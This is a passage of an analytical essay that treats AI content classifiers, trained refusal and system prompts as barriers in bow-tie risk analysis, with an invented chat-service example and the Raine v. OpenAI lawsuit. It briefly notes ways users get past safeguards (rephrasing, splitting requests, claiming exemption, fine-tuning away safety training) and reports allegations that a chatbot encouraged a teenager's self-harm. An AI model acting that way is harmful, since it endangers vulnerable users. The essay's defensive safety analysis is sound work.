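# Machine learning classifiers and guardrails as barriers in bow-tie analysis

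## Bow-tie diagrams, barriers and learned classifiers

Bow-tie analysis is a risk management method developed in the chemical and oil industries. An analyst draws a dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and the harm it could do on the right. On each connecting line, the analyst marks the measures, called barriers, that should stop one thing from leading to the next. The lines fan out from the centre on both sides, so the drawing looks like a bow tie.

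In a chemical plant, the barriers are mostly valves, walls, and alarms that an operator answers. Companies that run chatbots and video platforms rely instead on software that has learned from examples to recognise harmful content, which it then blocks or reports. The AI industry calls these filters guardrails, but it also uses the word for almost any other safeguard around a model, learned or not. Whether an engineer may draw such a filter on a bow-tie and count on it like a relief valve depends on the definition of "barrier", which is fairly strict in process safety.

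### The parts of the diagram

A bow-tie diagram shows threats on the left, the top event in the middle and consequences on the right, with barriers in between, according to a 2019 article in the chemical engineers' magazine CEP. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) works through an example for a gasoline storage tank.

The hazard is whatever could do harm, here a large quantity of gasoline in a tank. The top event is the moment when the operator loses control of the hazard, here when gasoline overflows the tank. At that point, there may be no injuries yet, and there is still time to act. The consequences, on the right of the diagram, are the worst credible outcomes if no barrier works. The tank has two main ones, depending on whether the vapour cloud ignites.

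Threats appear on the left of the diagram. A threat must be specific, and it must be enough to cause the top event by itself if nothing stops it. For example, a delivery larger than the space left in the tank is a threat. "Bad weather" is too broad to be a threat to a car driver, because fog and ice call for different barriers. The failure of a barrier is not a threat either. Manton and colleagues give the example of a car standing in a garage, where nothing happens if the brakes fail. The threat is driving at high speed, and the brakes are one of the barriers against it.

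Prevention barriers sit between a threat and the top event. On the tank, these include a level alarm together with the operator who responds to it, and an automatic trip that shuts off the flow. Mitigation barriers sit between the top event and its consequences. One example is the bund, a wall around the tank that holds the spill.

Each barrier can have side branches that show how it might fail. A degradation factor is a condition that weakens a barrier, such as a broken alarm that nobody has noticed. A degradation control, such as regular maintenance, keeps the barrier working but would not itself stop any gasoline. The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 involved degradation factors on both sides of the diagram. Some months earlier, the tank's overfill switch had gone out of service for maintenance and come back wrongly configured, so it no longer guarded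 against a high level. After the overflow, burning gasoline melted the sealant between the concrete sections of the bund and ran out through the gaps.

### Origins, and the book of 2018

The bow-tie is usually traced to the British company Imperial Chemical Industries and to notes for a lecture at the University of Queensland in 1979. Manton and colleagues date the first mentions to the 1980s, and the question seems unsettled. The method spread after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The public inquiry criticised the industry's poor understanding of its hazards, and Shell responded by developing the bow-tie further and building it into its safety management. Other companies followed, each with its own rules, which they mostly kept private.

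*Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a 2018 conference paper by Johnson, Manton and colleagues, reproduces a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers. The contractor had included everything with any connection to the top event. A manager who sees 52 barriers may well conclude that an accident cannot happen.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an arm of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and the Energy Institute in London jointly produced *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) to supply common rules. The book set the vocabulary used above. Older diagrams use "escalation factor" instead of "degradation factor", and an earlier draft of the book used "safeguard" instead of "degradation control". The book also gives a test for what can count as a barrier. Using that test, Johnson and colleagues expect one to five barriers on a typical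 threat line. Both conference papers come from people who worked on the book, so they are good evidence of what it means but weaker evidence that its rules improve safety. CCPS published the book in a series for techniques that have not yet become accepted standard practice. It is expert advice and does not bind regulators.

An older objection to bow-tie analysis is that it seems to assume accidents run in straight lines from cause to effect. Safety researchers such as Nancy Leveson and Erik Hollnagel have argued that accidents in complex systems do not happen this way. CCPS's *Bow Ties in Risk Management* answers that the diagram assumes no particular mechanism and only records what has to go right. That seems fair, but drawing separate lines makes it easy to overlook a single cause that weakens barriers on several of them. The book lists such shared faults among the method's drawbacks.

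### Effective, independent, auditable

The test has three parts. One is that a barrier must be effective, meaning it has the capacity to stop the threat completely or, on the right-hand side of the diagram, to reduce the harm significantly. Manton and colleagues describe this as being big enough, strong enough and fast enough. Capacity is different from reliability. A relief valve that is too small for the vessel is not effective, however dependably it opens, whereas one of the right size that sticks once in a hundred times is effective and has a known failure rate.

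This requirement rules out many things people often draw as barriers. Training and written procedures do not stop anything by themselves, so they are classed as degradation controls. A shutdown valve alone is only a barrier element, because an active barrier must also detect the problem and decide on a response. Exceptions are allowed, mainly for mitigation. One is a water curtain against ammonia that covers half of the wind directions and reduces the impact by 70%.

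Independence means that a barrier does not depend on the threat or on another barrier on the same line. If one fault disables two barriers, the analyst has counted one barrier twice. Johnson and colleagues, for instance, accept a pressure vessel's control system and alarm as two barriers only if each has its own instruments. Engineers call the failure of several barriers for the same reason a common-cause failure. Non-technical causes count too, since a cut in the maintenance budget can weaken every barrier on a site.

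The third word, auditable, gets the least explanation. The consultancy exida, which uses the term in a neighbouring field, says more explicitly that people must be able to audit the safeguard, once the plant is running, against the performance originally expected of it. Somebody must therefore have written down that expectation in a document called a performance standard.

### Protection layers, demands and availability

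A bow-tie in the CCPS style is qualitative. The numbers come from a related method, layer of protection analysis. P2SAC, a process-safety centre at Purdue University, says the method analyses one cause-consequence pair at a time, using preset values for how often the cause occurs, how often each protection layer fails and how bad the outcome is. According to CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the method arose from disputes over how many layers a plant needed, which the loudest or most persistent person sometimes won.

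Its basic quantity also lies hidden in every bow-tie. Harm gets past a barrier when two things are true together: something calls on the barrier, and the barrier fails. The first is a demand, which the CCPS glossary describes as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that the system does not perform its function when a demand comes. The risk reduction factor, or RRF, is the same number turned over:

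RRF = 1 / PFD

A trip that fails once in a hundred demands has a PFD of 0.01 and an RRF of 100. For several layers the analyst multiplies:

frequency of harm = frequency of the threat × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Suppose an oversized delivery arrives once in ten years, the alarm and operator fail one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Engineers also limit how much risk reduction they credit to a layer. In a podcast on plant control systems, the consultancy Kenexis discusses a limit of 10 on the risk reduction factor for a plant's ordinary control system.

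None of the three CCPS criteria explicitly requires a barrier to be switched on. That requirement, availability, comes from layer of protection analysis and day-to-day barrier management. exida expects a protection layer to have a reasonable probability of working, and the CCPS glossary treats reliability as a core attribute of a layer, with availability among the quantities that describe it. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, the PSA, wants barrier elements to have "integrity", which its *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) explains as their ability to be in place and intact at all times. In the colour code that Johnson and colleagues recommend for a barrier's current condition, green means "in place, available and effective" and black means that someone has turned the barrier off.

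How often a trip fails also depends on its availability. If it is out of service for 36 days a year and demands arrive at random, it will fail on about one demand in ten, even if it works perfectly the rest of the year.

### How a learned classifier works

A learned classifier is a model trained on examples. For a chat service, the developer collects messages and has people, or another model, label each one as harmful or harmless. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until the harmful examples mostly get high scores and the harmless ones low scores. The trained classifier computes a score for any new message, say between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags each message that scores above it. Depending on the service, the software may then block the message or send it to a person.

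The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The operator cannot bring both to zero by moving the threshold, because the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap. A chemistry student's question about oxidisers can look much like a bomb-maker's, especially if the bomb-maker phrases it as homework. Lowering the threshold flags more of both kinds of question. At the lowest threshold the classifier flags everything, so the miss rate is zero but the service is useless. Only a classifier that separates harmful from harmless items better can reduce both rates at once.

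An overfill trip on a gasoline tank and a classifier both act at a threshold. The trip's threshold is a physical level, so an engineer can say how much room remains in the tank when it acts. A classifier score of 0.8 has no comparable meaning. The error rates at that threshold are measured by running the classifier on a set of test messages, and they hold for real traffic only to the extent that the traffic resembles that set.

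### The example: a chat service

The following service is invented, and so are all its numbers, which are round for the sake of the arithmetic.

A company runs a chat service on a model that is able to write instructions for making a weapon. The service must not give them out. It handles 10 million messages a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is a prohibited request. That makes 100 a day. In bow-tie terms the hazard is a model with this ability, open to the public. The threat is a user who asks for the instructions, and the top event is their delivery to that user. The consequence is that somebody builds the weapon and uses it. The company has four safeguards:

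| Safeguard | What it works on | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The request, inside the model itself | No figure assumed | No figure assumed |
| Input classifier | Each message, before the model answers | 5% | 0.1% |
| Output classifier | Each answer, before the user sees it | 5% | 0.1% |
| Human review | Conversations that a classifier has flagged | 10% | No figure assumed |

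Trained refusal is the model's learned tendency to decline prohibited requests. The reviewer's 10% applies only to prohibited conversations that reach the reviewer. The position of human review on the diagram depends on its timing. It is on the prevention side if the service holds back an answer until a reviewer has decided, and on the mitigation side if the reviewer reads the conversation the next day and can only close the account or call the police.

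If the miss rates were taken as probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs), each classifier would have a PFD of 0.05 and a risk reduction factor of 20, and the reviewer would have a PFD of 0.1 and a factor of 10. A designer who wants to claim these figures can use the CCPS criteria to check whether they are justified.

On an average day the input classifier flags 95 of the 100 prohibited messages and lets 5 through. It also flags 0.1% of the nearly 10 million harmless ones, or about 10,000. Despite this low false-alarm rate, only about one flag in 106 is genuine. Suppose the company lowers the threshold until the classifier misses only 2% of prohibited messages, and the false-alarm rate rises to 1%. Three fewer prohibited messages then get through each day, but the classifier flags about 90,000 more harmless ones.

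## When a classifier is a whole barrier and when it is only part of one

The input classifier in the example flags 95 of the 100 prohibited messages that arrive each day, but flagging alone doesn't stop any of them. A flag is only a record in a database, and the model will still answer the message unless other software or a person acts on the flag. Process safety has a rule for equipment that only detects a problem.

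### Detect, decide, act

CCPS requires a barrier to prevent the top event, or to reduce its consequences, "on its own". A passive barrier such as a bund does this just by being in place. An active barrier must contain an element that detects the problem, one that decides what to do and one that acts. In an emergency shutdown, a sensor detects the pressure, a logic controller decides that it is too high, and a valve closes.

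People can supply some of the elements. In another of CCPS's examples, a detector senses a fire, and an operator who hears the alarm decides to start the water deluge. The acting element can consist of several pieces of equipment, in this case a seawater pump, a fire pump, the fire main and the deluge pipework.

People often call a whole content filter a classifier, which makes its parts easy to confuse. Strictly, the classifier only computes a score. A threshold turns the score into a decision, and other code withholds the answer or ends the session. Even a very accurate classifier is therefore only the sensor in the barrier. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that developers pair detection with an intervention. The interventions it lists include blocking or changing a response, ending the session, sending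 the content to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police.

### Six safeguards

| Safeguard | Detects | Decides | Acts | Place on the bow-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that only logs | Yes | No | No | Barrier element |
| Classifier that blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barrier, if it also meets the CCPS criteria |
| Classifier that alerts a person | Yes | The person does | The person does | Barrier element; a barrier only together with the person |
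| Written usage policy | No | No | No | Degradation control, or not on the diagram |
| Red-team exercise | No | No | No | Degradation control |
| Staff training | No | No | No | Degradation control, or not on the diagram |

A company might run a new classifier in logging mode for a few weeks to see how many false alarms it raises. During those weeks, the classifier is only a sensor, because nothing acts on its output. The log can still be useful. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can search old logs for patterns that real-time detection missed, to find a classifier's blind spots. If engineers do this every week and retrain the classifier on what they find, the review is a degradation control for the blocking barrier.

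A classifier and the code that blocks the messages it flags together form a complete barrier. Entering only the classifier's miss rate on the bow-tie leaves out failures of the blocking code. The example assumes that the classifier misses 5% of prohibited messages. If the blocking code also fails on 2% of the messages that the classifier flags, the barrier lets through 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, or about 7% of prohibited messages.

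An alert to a person corresponds to the barrier type CCPS calls active hardware plus human, which also includes a tank alarm and its operator. The person needs enough time, authority and means to act. If reviewers can read flagged conversations but only a manager who does not work weekends can close accounts, there is no barrier at weekends. Reviewers also make mistakes. CCPS advises analysts to ask which barrier or degradation control an error would defeat, rather than show "human error" as a threat on the left, as many older bow-ties do. A reviewer who dismisses a genuine alert defeats the review barrier, so the mistake should be shown as a degradation factor of that barrier.

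A written policy cannot stop a message by itself, but it can help keep a barrier working, for instance by settling borderline cases when reviewers disagree about what counts as a weapon instruction. Developers can also train a classifier from written rules, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. The policy then shapes the detector, but it affects messages only through that detector.

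In a red-team exercise, testers attack the service to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The Frontier Model Forum lists red teams among the ways to test safeguards. This fits the bow-tie reading of red teaming as a test of barriers, although some published diagrams of AI systems draw it as a barrier itself. The exercise helps stop later prohibited requests only if somebody uses the results to repair the classifier. Without that repair, it is hard to call the exercise even a degradation control.

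CCPS gives an example close to staff training, the competence of an operator running a reactor whose contents give off heat. Competence alone cannot keep the reactor under control, but it supports a critical barrier, so it can appear there as a degradation control. Showing training beside every barrier would clutter the diagram, and CCPS would otherwise leave it to the company's general safety management. The training of the chat service's reviewers probably belongs on the diagram, since they make the decision in a barrier.

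A degradation control may be essential even though it does not count as a barrier. CCPS thinks all 52 entries on the drilling contractor's diagram were probably important, though most of them only supported a few real barriers.

### Equinor's three roles for AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), by Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, makes a similar distinction for AI in oil and gas plants. In Equinor's scheme, a barrier typically combines technical elements (equipment) with operational elements (safety-critical tasks that people carry out).

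An AI application can itself be a technical barrier element, for example by shutting down equipment as an accident develops. It can influence other technical elements, such as by monitoring data from across the plant for signs that one of them is failing. It can also influence operators' tasks, such as by diagnosing the state of the plant when many alarms are sounding at once. Ringstad and colleagues call AI that only influences equipment or people a performance-shaping factor.

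An AI tool that supports a barrier can act as a degradation control, but it can also become a degradation factor. Plants produce plenty of data from normal operation but very little from accidents, so a model trained on those data may be weakest in an accident, when operators most need it. Operators may also rely on the tool too heavily or lose their own skill.

On the chat service, a blocking classifier has the first of these roles, being part of a barrier, while software that checks the classifier for faults influences a technical element. A tool that summarises long conversations for the reviewer influences an operator's task. The classifier that alerts the reviewer is harder to place. No reviewer can read 10 million messages a day, so the reviewer has nothing to review without the alert, even though the classifier seems to be an aid to the reviewer.

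One way to decide whether an AI tool is a barrier element or an influence is to imagine removing it. Without their diagnostic tool, the control-room operators would still have the alarms and could still respond, though perhaps more slowly, so the tool is an influence. Without the classifier, the reviewers could not begin their task, so the classifier is a barrier element, and the barrier misses every message the classifier misses. Ringstad and colleagues do not offer this test, and their framework is a proposal that still needs practical methods. But because AI can fill the different roles they describe, knowing that a plant or a chatbot uses AI for safety tells us little about it.

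### Raine v. OpenAI: alleged detection without action

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him information about methods, while OpenAI's moderation software recorded the danger. The figures below also come from the family's side.

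Fortune (2025) reported from the original complaint that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence. The later *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, repeats these numbers and says 23 messages scored over 90%. The lawyers also describe a rise from two or three flagged messages a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

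The family says OpenAI already had the means to act, because ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text and refused to draw a public figure when Adam asked. In bow-tie terms, the family alleges that OpenAI had a detector and an actuator but did not connect them for self-harm. A later suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy makes a similar argument. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her family's lawyers contrast OpenAI's firm rule on copyrighted text with its weaker guidance on medical advice.

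The lawyers say that the moderation software scored every message in real time. The timing matters because scores computed after Adam's death would show what the classifier could detect, but not that OpenAI had a warning at the time and did nothing with it.

The decision rule also matters a great deal. A rule to act on any score over 90% would have required action on 23 messages, and a 50% threshold would have required it on 181. The last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, according to the parents' suit as reported by Courthouse News. If that is right, no reasonable threshold would have caught it, and the case includes a failure to detect as well as an alleged failure to act.

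OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI also relied on its terms of service, which it said barred users under 18 and prohibited content about suicide or self-harm, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

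Both sides could be right about the messages, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times without anyone ending the conversations. A referral is an action of a kind, but it leaves the last step to the person in danger, who may be the least able to take it. It would be hard to credit a referral as a complete barrier without evidence of how often people follow it. The terms of service are a written usage policy and, whatever their value as a legal defence, cannot detect a crisis or interrupt a conversation.

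As far as public reports show, no trial has tested these claims. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI, which OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. The judge paused all twelve cases until the courts assigned a trial judge to the group, and made no finding about what happened to Adam. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that lawyers filed four more suits in October 2026 and expected them to join the group.

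### Trained refusal: a barrier or a milder hazard?

The chat model's trained refusal may belong in the bow-tie's description of the hazard rather than among its barriers. If a factory replaces a toxic solvent with a less toxic one, its engineers change the description of the hazard instead of drawing a new barrier. A spill then does less harm even if every barrier fails. Similarly, a model that has learned to refuse may simply be a less dangerous model.

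There is a reasonable case for treating a model's refusal as part of the hazard, because the two may not be separate. Developers train a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that also hold its knowledge of chemistry. An engineer cannot point to a sensor or a valve inside the model, or take the refusal out for repair while the rest keeps running. Refusal is also poorly separated from the threat, because the user's message is the threat and can also stop the model from refusing.

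The argument for calling refusal a barrier is that the model has to treat requests differently, unlike a less toxic solvent, which is safer for everyone. To refuse a bomb-maker and still answer a chemistry student, the model must somehow tell their requests apart, choose a response and withhold the instructions from the bomb-maker. The Frontier Model Forum reports that models with too much refusal training decline legitimate medical questions, which is the same false-alarm problem that a separate classifier has. In a passage that Edelson PC quotes from a copyright case, OpenAI describes refusal in much the same way, saying that the model learns to detect that a response would carry a risk of harm and then stops.

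The consequences of a failure also favour treating safety training as a barrier. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour without altering its underlying capabilities. Users can sometimes get past it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps, and a few dozen harmful training examples can undo it. The user then gets the instructions in full. Replacing a toxic solvent with a non-toxic one removes the hazard itself, so it cannot fail in this way.

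A model that never learned the dangerous material, because its developer filtered it out of the training data, is a closer match for the milder solvent. The match is still imperfect, since a user may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the conversation. But the developer has at least tried to reduce what the model can do, and not only what it will do.

On balance, trained refusal looks more like a barrier than a property of the hazard, although it has no separable parts and may still fail the CCPS criteria. An analyst can treat it either way, as long as it is counted only once. In an illustrative case with no input classifier, the model refuses 90 of the 100 prohibited requests a day. The analyst can start from the 100 requests and count refusal as a barrier that stops 90, or start from the 10 answers the model begins to write. Either way, 10 answers reach the output classifier, which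 misses 5% of them, so one gets out every two days on average. An analyst who starts from the 10 answers and then credits refusal again will wrongly expect one every 20 days.

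## Physical, functional, symbolic and immaterial safeguards

A locked door and a "no entry" sign can both keep people out of a room, but the sign works only on people who read it and choose to obey. Erik Hollnagel, a critic of linear accident models, classified barriers by differences of this kind. His classification is useful for AI safeguards because some of them seem to block an action outright but, like the sign, depend on being read and obeyed.

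### Functions and systems

Hollnagel (2004), in *Barriers and Accident Prevention*, defines a barrier as something that can prevent an event or protect against its consequences, and distinguishes the barrier's function from the barrier system. Muniz de Almeida (2008), in *Análise de barreiras e o modelo de ressonância funcional de acidentes*, describes the function as the barrier's purpose, or the specific way it achieves that purpose. The system is the physical or organisational structure that carries out the function. Svenson (2000), in *Accident Analysis and Barrier Function (AEB) Method*, a manual written for Sweden's nuclear inspectorate, makes the same distinction.

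Different barrier systems can perform the same function. Hollnagel (2008), in *Risk plus barriers = safety?*, names four kinds of barrier system, and a town that wants to keep heavy lorries off a weak bridge could use any of them.

A physical barrier blocks the way just by being there. A town could set two concrete posts too close together for a lorry to fit between them. The driver doesn't need to notice the posts or understand what they are for.

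A functional barrier blocks an action until a precondition is met. The town could install a gate that opens only when a scale in the road reads less than five tonnes. Padlocks and access codes are functional barriers too.

A symbolic barrier, such as a sign showing a weight limit, can work only if someone interprets it. Muniz de Almeida's table also lists written procedures and work permits as symbolic barriers.

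An incorporeal barrier, which Hollnagel earlier called immaterial, is not physically present where it applies. For example, a driver might turn back from the bridge, even though there is no sign, because they know the haulage company's rules forbid lorries from using it. The barrier then consists of the driver's knowledge of the rule and willingness to follow it.

### The bus at Gedser

Hollnagel's book begins with an accident that shows how symbolic barriers can fail. On 28 May 2002, a double-decker bus came off the ferry at Gedser in Denmark and drove into the low roof over a customs booth. The crash killed four people and put 18 in hospital. Buses were supposed to use another lane, and the driver had passed three signs warning about the height.

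The port's barriers also included blinking signals that a photocell switched on. According to *Barriers and Accident Prevention*, no lamp or sensor had failed and no dirt or branches hid the signs. The driver apparently did not notice them, perhaps because he was following the cars in front.

The photocell matters for the comparison with AI because it made part of the barrier automatic without making the barrier functional. The equipment could respond to a vehicle, but only by producing another signal for the driver to interpret. If the photocell had kept a gate closed, the driver's attention would have mattered much less. After the accident, the port eliminated the hazard itself by removing the roof, which was no longer needed because the booth was out of use.

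### Judging the quality of a barrier

Hollnagel also proposed criteria for comparing barriers:

- how well the barrier achieves its purpose
- what resources it needs
- how robust it is
- how long it takes to put in place
- whether it suits safety-critical tasks
- whether it is available when needed
- how easily people can evaluate it
- how far it depends on people

Several of these overlap with the CCPS criteria. Cost and delay do not, since a barrier that is expensive and slow to install can still work well, but they help explain why signs are so common. The town could put up a weight-limit sign in an afternoon, whereas the gate needs a scale, a power supply and someone to maintain it. Similarly, a chat company can rewrite its instructions to the model within minutes, but a new classifier needs labelled examples, training and testing.

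Muniz de Almeida reports that Hale and colleagues think Hollnagel's idea of a barrier is too broad and invites confusion between barriers and the management tasks that keep them effective. The CCPS rules avoid this confusion by treating procedures and training as degradation controls. Neither usage is simply wrong, as Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, found no common terminology across industries. But calling a usage policy an "incorporeal barrier" does not establish that it can go on a CCPS bow-tie as a barrier, because Hollnagel's types describe how a safeguard works, not whether it meets the CCPS criteria.

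### Six AI safeguards

Hollnagel did not write about chatbots, so the following sorting is an application of his types.

| Safeguard | Type | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with no network connection | Physical | Nobody connects it or carries data in or out |
| Access key | Functional | Only authorised people hold a valid key |
| Blocking classifier | Functional | Harmful messages score above the threshold |
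| Warning label | Symbolic | The user reads it and takes it seriously |
| System prompt | Symbolic | The model interprets it and follows it |
| Usage policy | Incorporeal | The user knows the rules and chooses to keep them |

A company might test a new model on a machine with no network cable and no wireless hardware. With this physical barrier, data cannot leave over the network, whatever the model or an outside attacker tries. If the machine has a cable but a firewall rule rejects the traffic, the barrier is functional. People may call both machines "isolated", but an administrator can undo the second machine's isolation with one wrong line in a configuration file.

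An access key is a secret string of characters that a program sends with each request to the model. The server compares the key with a list and rejects the request if there is no match. Access keys are very similar to the access codes in Muniz de Almeida's table.

Users can see a warning label, such as a note under the text box that the chatbot makes mistakes. The usage policy, however, is usually on another page, and most users have probably never opened it. If they follow it, it is because they know roughly what is allowed or have their own reasons to behave. Closing the accounts of people who break the policy is a separate safeguard, with its own detector and action.

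The type of a safeguard also affects which threats it can stop. *Barriers and Accident Prevention* dismisses the possibility that the Gedser driver saw the signs and wilfully ignored them, and notes that accident analysis usually excludes deliberate malicious acts. In the chat service example, the threat is such an act. A warning label or usage policy can do almost nothing to stop a user who asks for weapon instructions, because that user already knows the request is forbidden. The same label might help on another threat line, such as one where a patient would otherwise trust the chatbot's suggested dose without checking it.

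### The system prompt

The system prompt is text that a service's operator writes and the software places before every conversation. It might describe the chatbot's job, set its tone and forbid certain subjects. Users normally don't see it.

The instruction "never give instructions for making a weapon" in a system prompt only becomes part of the text that the model processes. No other component checks whether the answer complies. The prompt is easy to mistake for a setting because, on a typical settings page, the operator might enter it just below the maximum length of an answer. But the software enforces the maximum length by cutting off the answer when it reaches the limit, whatever the model was about to write.

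An operator who wants to prevent a chatbot from searching the web can remove the search tool from the software. This barrier is functional because a search then has a precondition that can't be met. The model may still produce a request to search, but the software can't carry it out. The operator can instead leave the tool in place and write "do not search the web" in the system prompt. This barrier has the same function but is symbolic, because a search will still happen if the model produces a request for one.

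A system prompt can be classed as a symbolic barrier because its effect depends on how the model interprets it. The category fits imperfectly, since Hollnagel's classification was made for people who read signs, and a model is software. Software also follows its configuration file, which nobody would call a symbolic barrier. However, a programmer has fixed in advance what each value in that file does, while a model's response to an English sentence comes from training and can change with the rest of the conversation. The user also writes into the same stream of text as the operator, as if drivers could put up their own signs next to the official ones. A user can claim to be a safety inspector who is exempt from the rule, and the model has to resolve the conflict.

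The system prompt is delivered more reliably than a road sign, but it is no better enforced. The driver at Gedser could look the other way, whereas the software supplies the prompt to the model every time.

In practice, such a barrier can be classed as symbolic if the forbidden action can still happen when the person or system receiving the instruction disregards it. By this test, a system prompt is symbolic even if the model follows it 99 times in 100. The compliance rate is worth measuring because it shows how well the barrier performs, but it does not change the barrier's type. On a bow-tie, the prompt probably belongs with the model's trained refusal, since it acts through the same model and has no detector or actuator of its own.

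### Is a blocking classifier really functional?

The blocking classifier easily passes the same test, because its precondition for an answer, a score below the threshold, applies whether or not the user agrees.

The score leaves doubt about which type of barrier the classifier is. It is a statistical judgement about what a message means, and judging meaning sounds a lot like the interpretation that defines a symbolic barrier. The scale at the bridge, by contrast, measures weight, which is what could break the bridge.

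But ordinary functional barriers also rely on proxies for what their owners care about. A server that checks an access key verifies only that the key is valid, not whether the sender is the employee who received it or a thief who copied it. An airbag, which Muniz de Almeida lists as functional, inflates when sensor readings match those of a crash. In both cases, the precondition is exact but is only an imperfect indicator of the danger. If that disqualified a barrier, few functional barriers would remain.

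The blocking classifier therefore seems to be a functional barrier, but the connection is unusually loose and easy for a user to exploit. A thief has to obtain a secret to get past an access key, whereas a user may only need to rephrase a request to get past a classifier, and can keep trying. In the example, the barrier fails on the five messages a day that the classifier misses, even though the blocking code handles them as its programmers intended.

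Hollnagel argues that a barrier can work even if nobody knows exactly what set off the event. Sprinklers, for example, act on a fire however it began. Disconnecting a machine from the network also stops remote attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Classifiers have this advantage only in part. An input classifier responds to the form of the request, so if its training examples included homework questions and fictional stories but no requests written as poems, its developers have little reason to expect the same miss rate on poems. An output classifier depends somewhat less on how the request is written, since weapon instructions may look alike whatever question produced them.

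Some classifiers are language models that judge each message against a written policy. These combine two of Hollnagel's types. The blocking code is functional, but the decision to block depends on how a model interprets a text, so the classifier has the same weakness as a system prompt. An analyst who labels such a safeguard only "functional" would miss this weakness.

### "Guardrail" as a metaphor

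A guardrail on a mountain road is a physical barrier, the type that depends least on interpretation, but companies often use the word for the types that depend on interpretation most. People in the industry might call most of the six safeguards in the table above guardrails, although only the disconnected machine is a physical barrier.

Staff at the digital agency dxw argued among themselves about the word "guardrail". The case against it in dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026) is that a physical guardrail is tangible and fairly predictable, and that people can usually see the damage when it fails. This last point may matter most for risk analysis. A driver can report the gap where a car broke through a guardrail, but a prohibited message that gets past a classifier looks like ordinary traffic in the log because the classifier scored it that way.

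The safety engineer John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York also consider the metaphor misleading. *New white paper* (2024), the university's announcement of their work, suggests that guardrails may be a simplistic view of how to control AI risks. It proposes drawing on safety engineering for more specific strategies, especially for general-purpose AI.

The hierarchy of controls, a tool from safety engineering, ranks measures by how much protection they are likely to give. The usual version in workplace safety has five steps. An employer should first try to eliminate the hazard, then to substitute something less dangerous. The next steps are engineering controls, such as a guard around a blade, followed by administrative controls, such as training and shorter shifts. The last step is protective equipment for the worker.

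For the chat service, elimination would mean not offering the model to the public, and substitution would mean offering one that never learned the dangerous chemistry. A blocking classifier is an engineering control, while the usage policy and the reviewers' instructions are administrative controls. Protective equipment has no obvious counterpart, since the people the weapon would harm are not users of the service.

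The hierarchy and Hollnagel's types partly agree, because both favour measures that work without anyone's cooperation. They are still different scales, since removing the roof at Gedser is at the top of the hierarchy but is not a barrier of any type.

McDermid and colleagues adapt the hierarchy to AI by placing human control above controls inside the model, but they doubt whether this order is right. They are wary of letting a model guard itself, and a reviewer stands outside the model, so a trick that changes the model's behaviour need not work on the reviewer. But workplace safety normally ranks equipment above human vigilance, because people get tired and miss things. People are also slow. At two minutes a message, reading the chat service's 10 million daily messages would take about 42,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, whereas a control inside the model acts on every message.

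The better choice probably depends on the task. For a rare and irreversible action, such as a large bank transfer by an AI agent, requiring a person to approve each transfer is a strong control, particularly if the software cannot send the money without that approval. The approval is then a precondition, which makes the barrier functional even though one of its elements is human. For a stream of chat messages, a person can see only a small selection, and the ranking looks much harder to defend.

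## Effectiveness: how much risk reduction a classifier can be credited with

CCPS requires a prevention barrier to be able to stop the threat completely. Read strictly, this rules out the chat service's input classifier, which misses 5% of prohibited messages. But engineers still draw an overfill trip as a barrier, even though it also fails sometimes. Layer of protection analysis has a looser standard, under which analysts credit a layer for reducing the risk by a stated factor.

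A relief valve of the right size can satisfy both views, because when it sticks, the cause is unrelated to the surge. A classifier's misses, however, depend on the message. It normally gives the same message the same score every time, so it always misses some messages and always catches others, like a valve that is too small for one surge in twenty. Under the strict test, this is a lack of capacity, however reliably the software runs.

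Rejecting every classifier on this ground seems too severe, since a relief valve that is too small for one surge in twenty still protects the vessel from the other nineteen. Crediting a classifier with partial protection requires a number, and the miss rate is the obvious candidate.

### A factor of 20, on one condition

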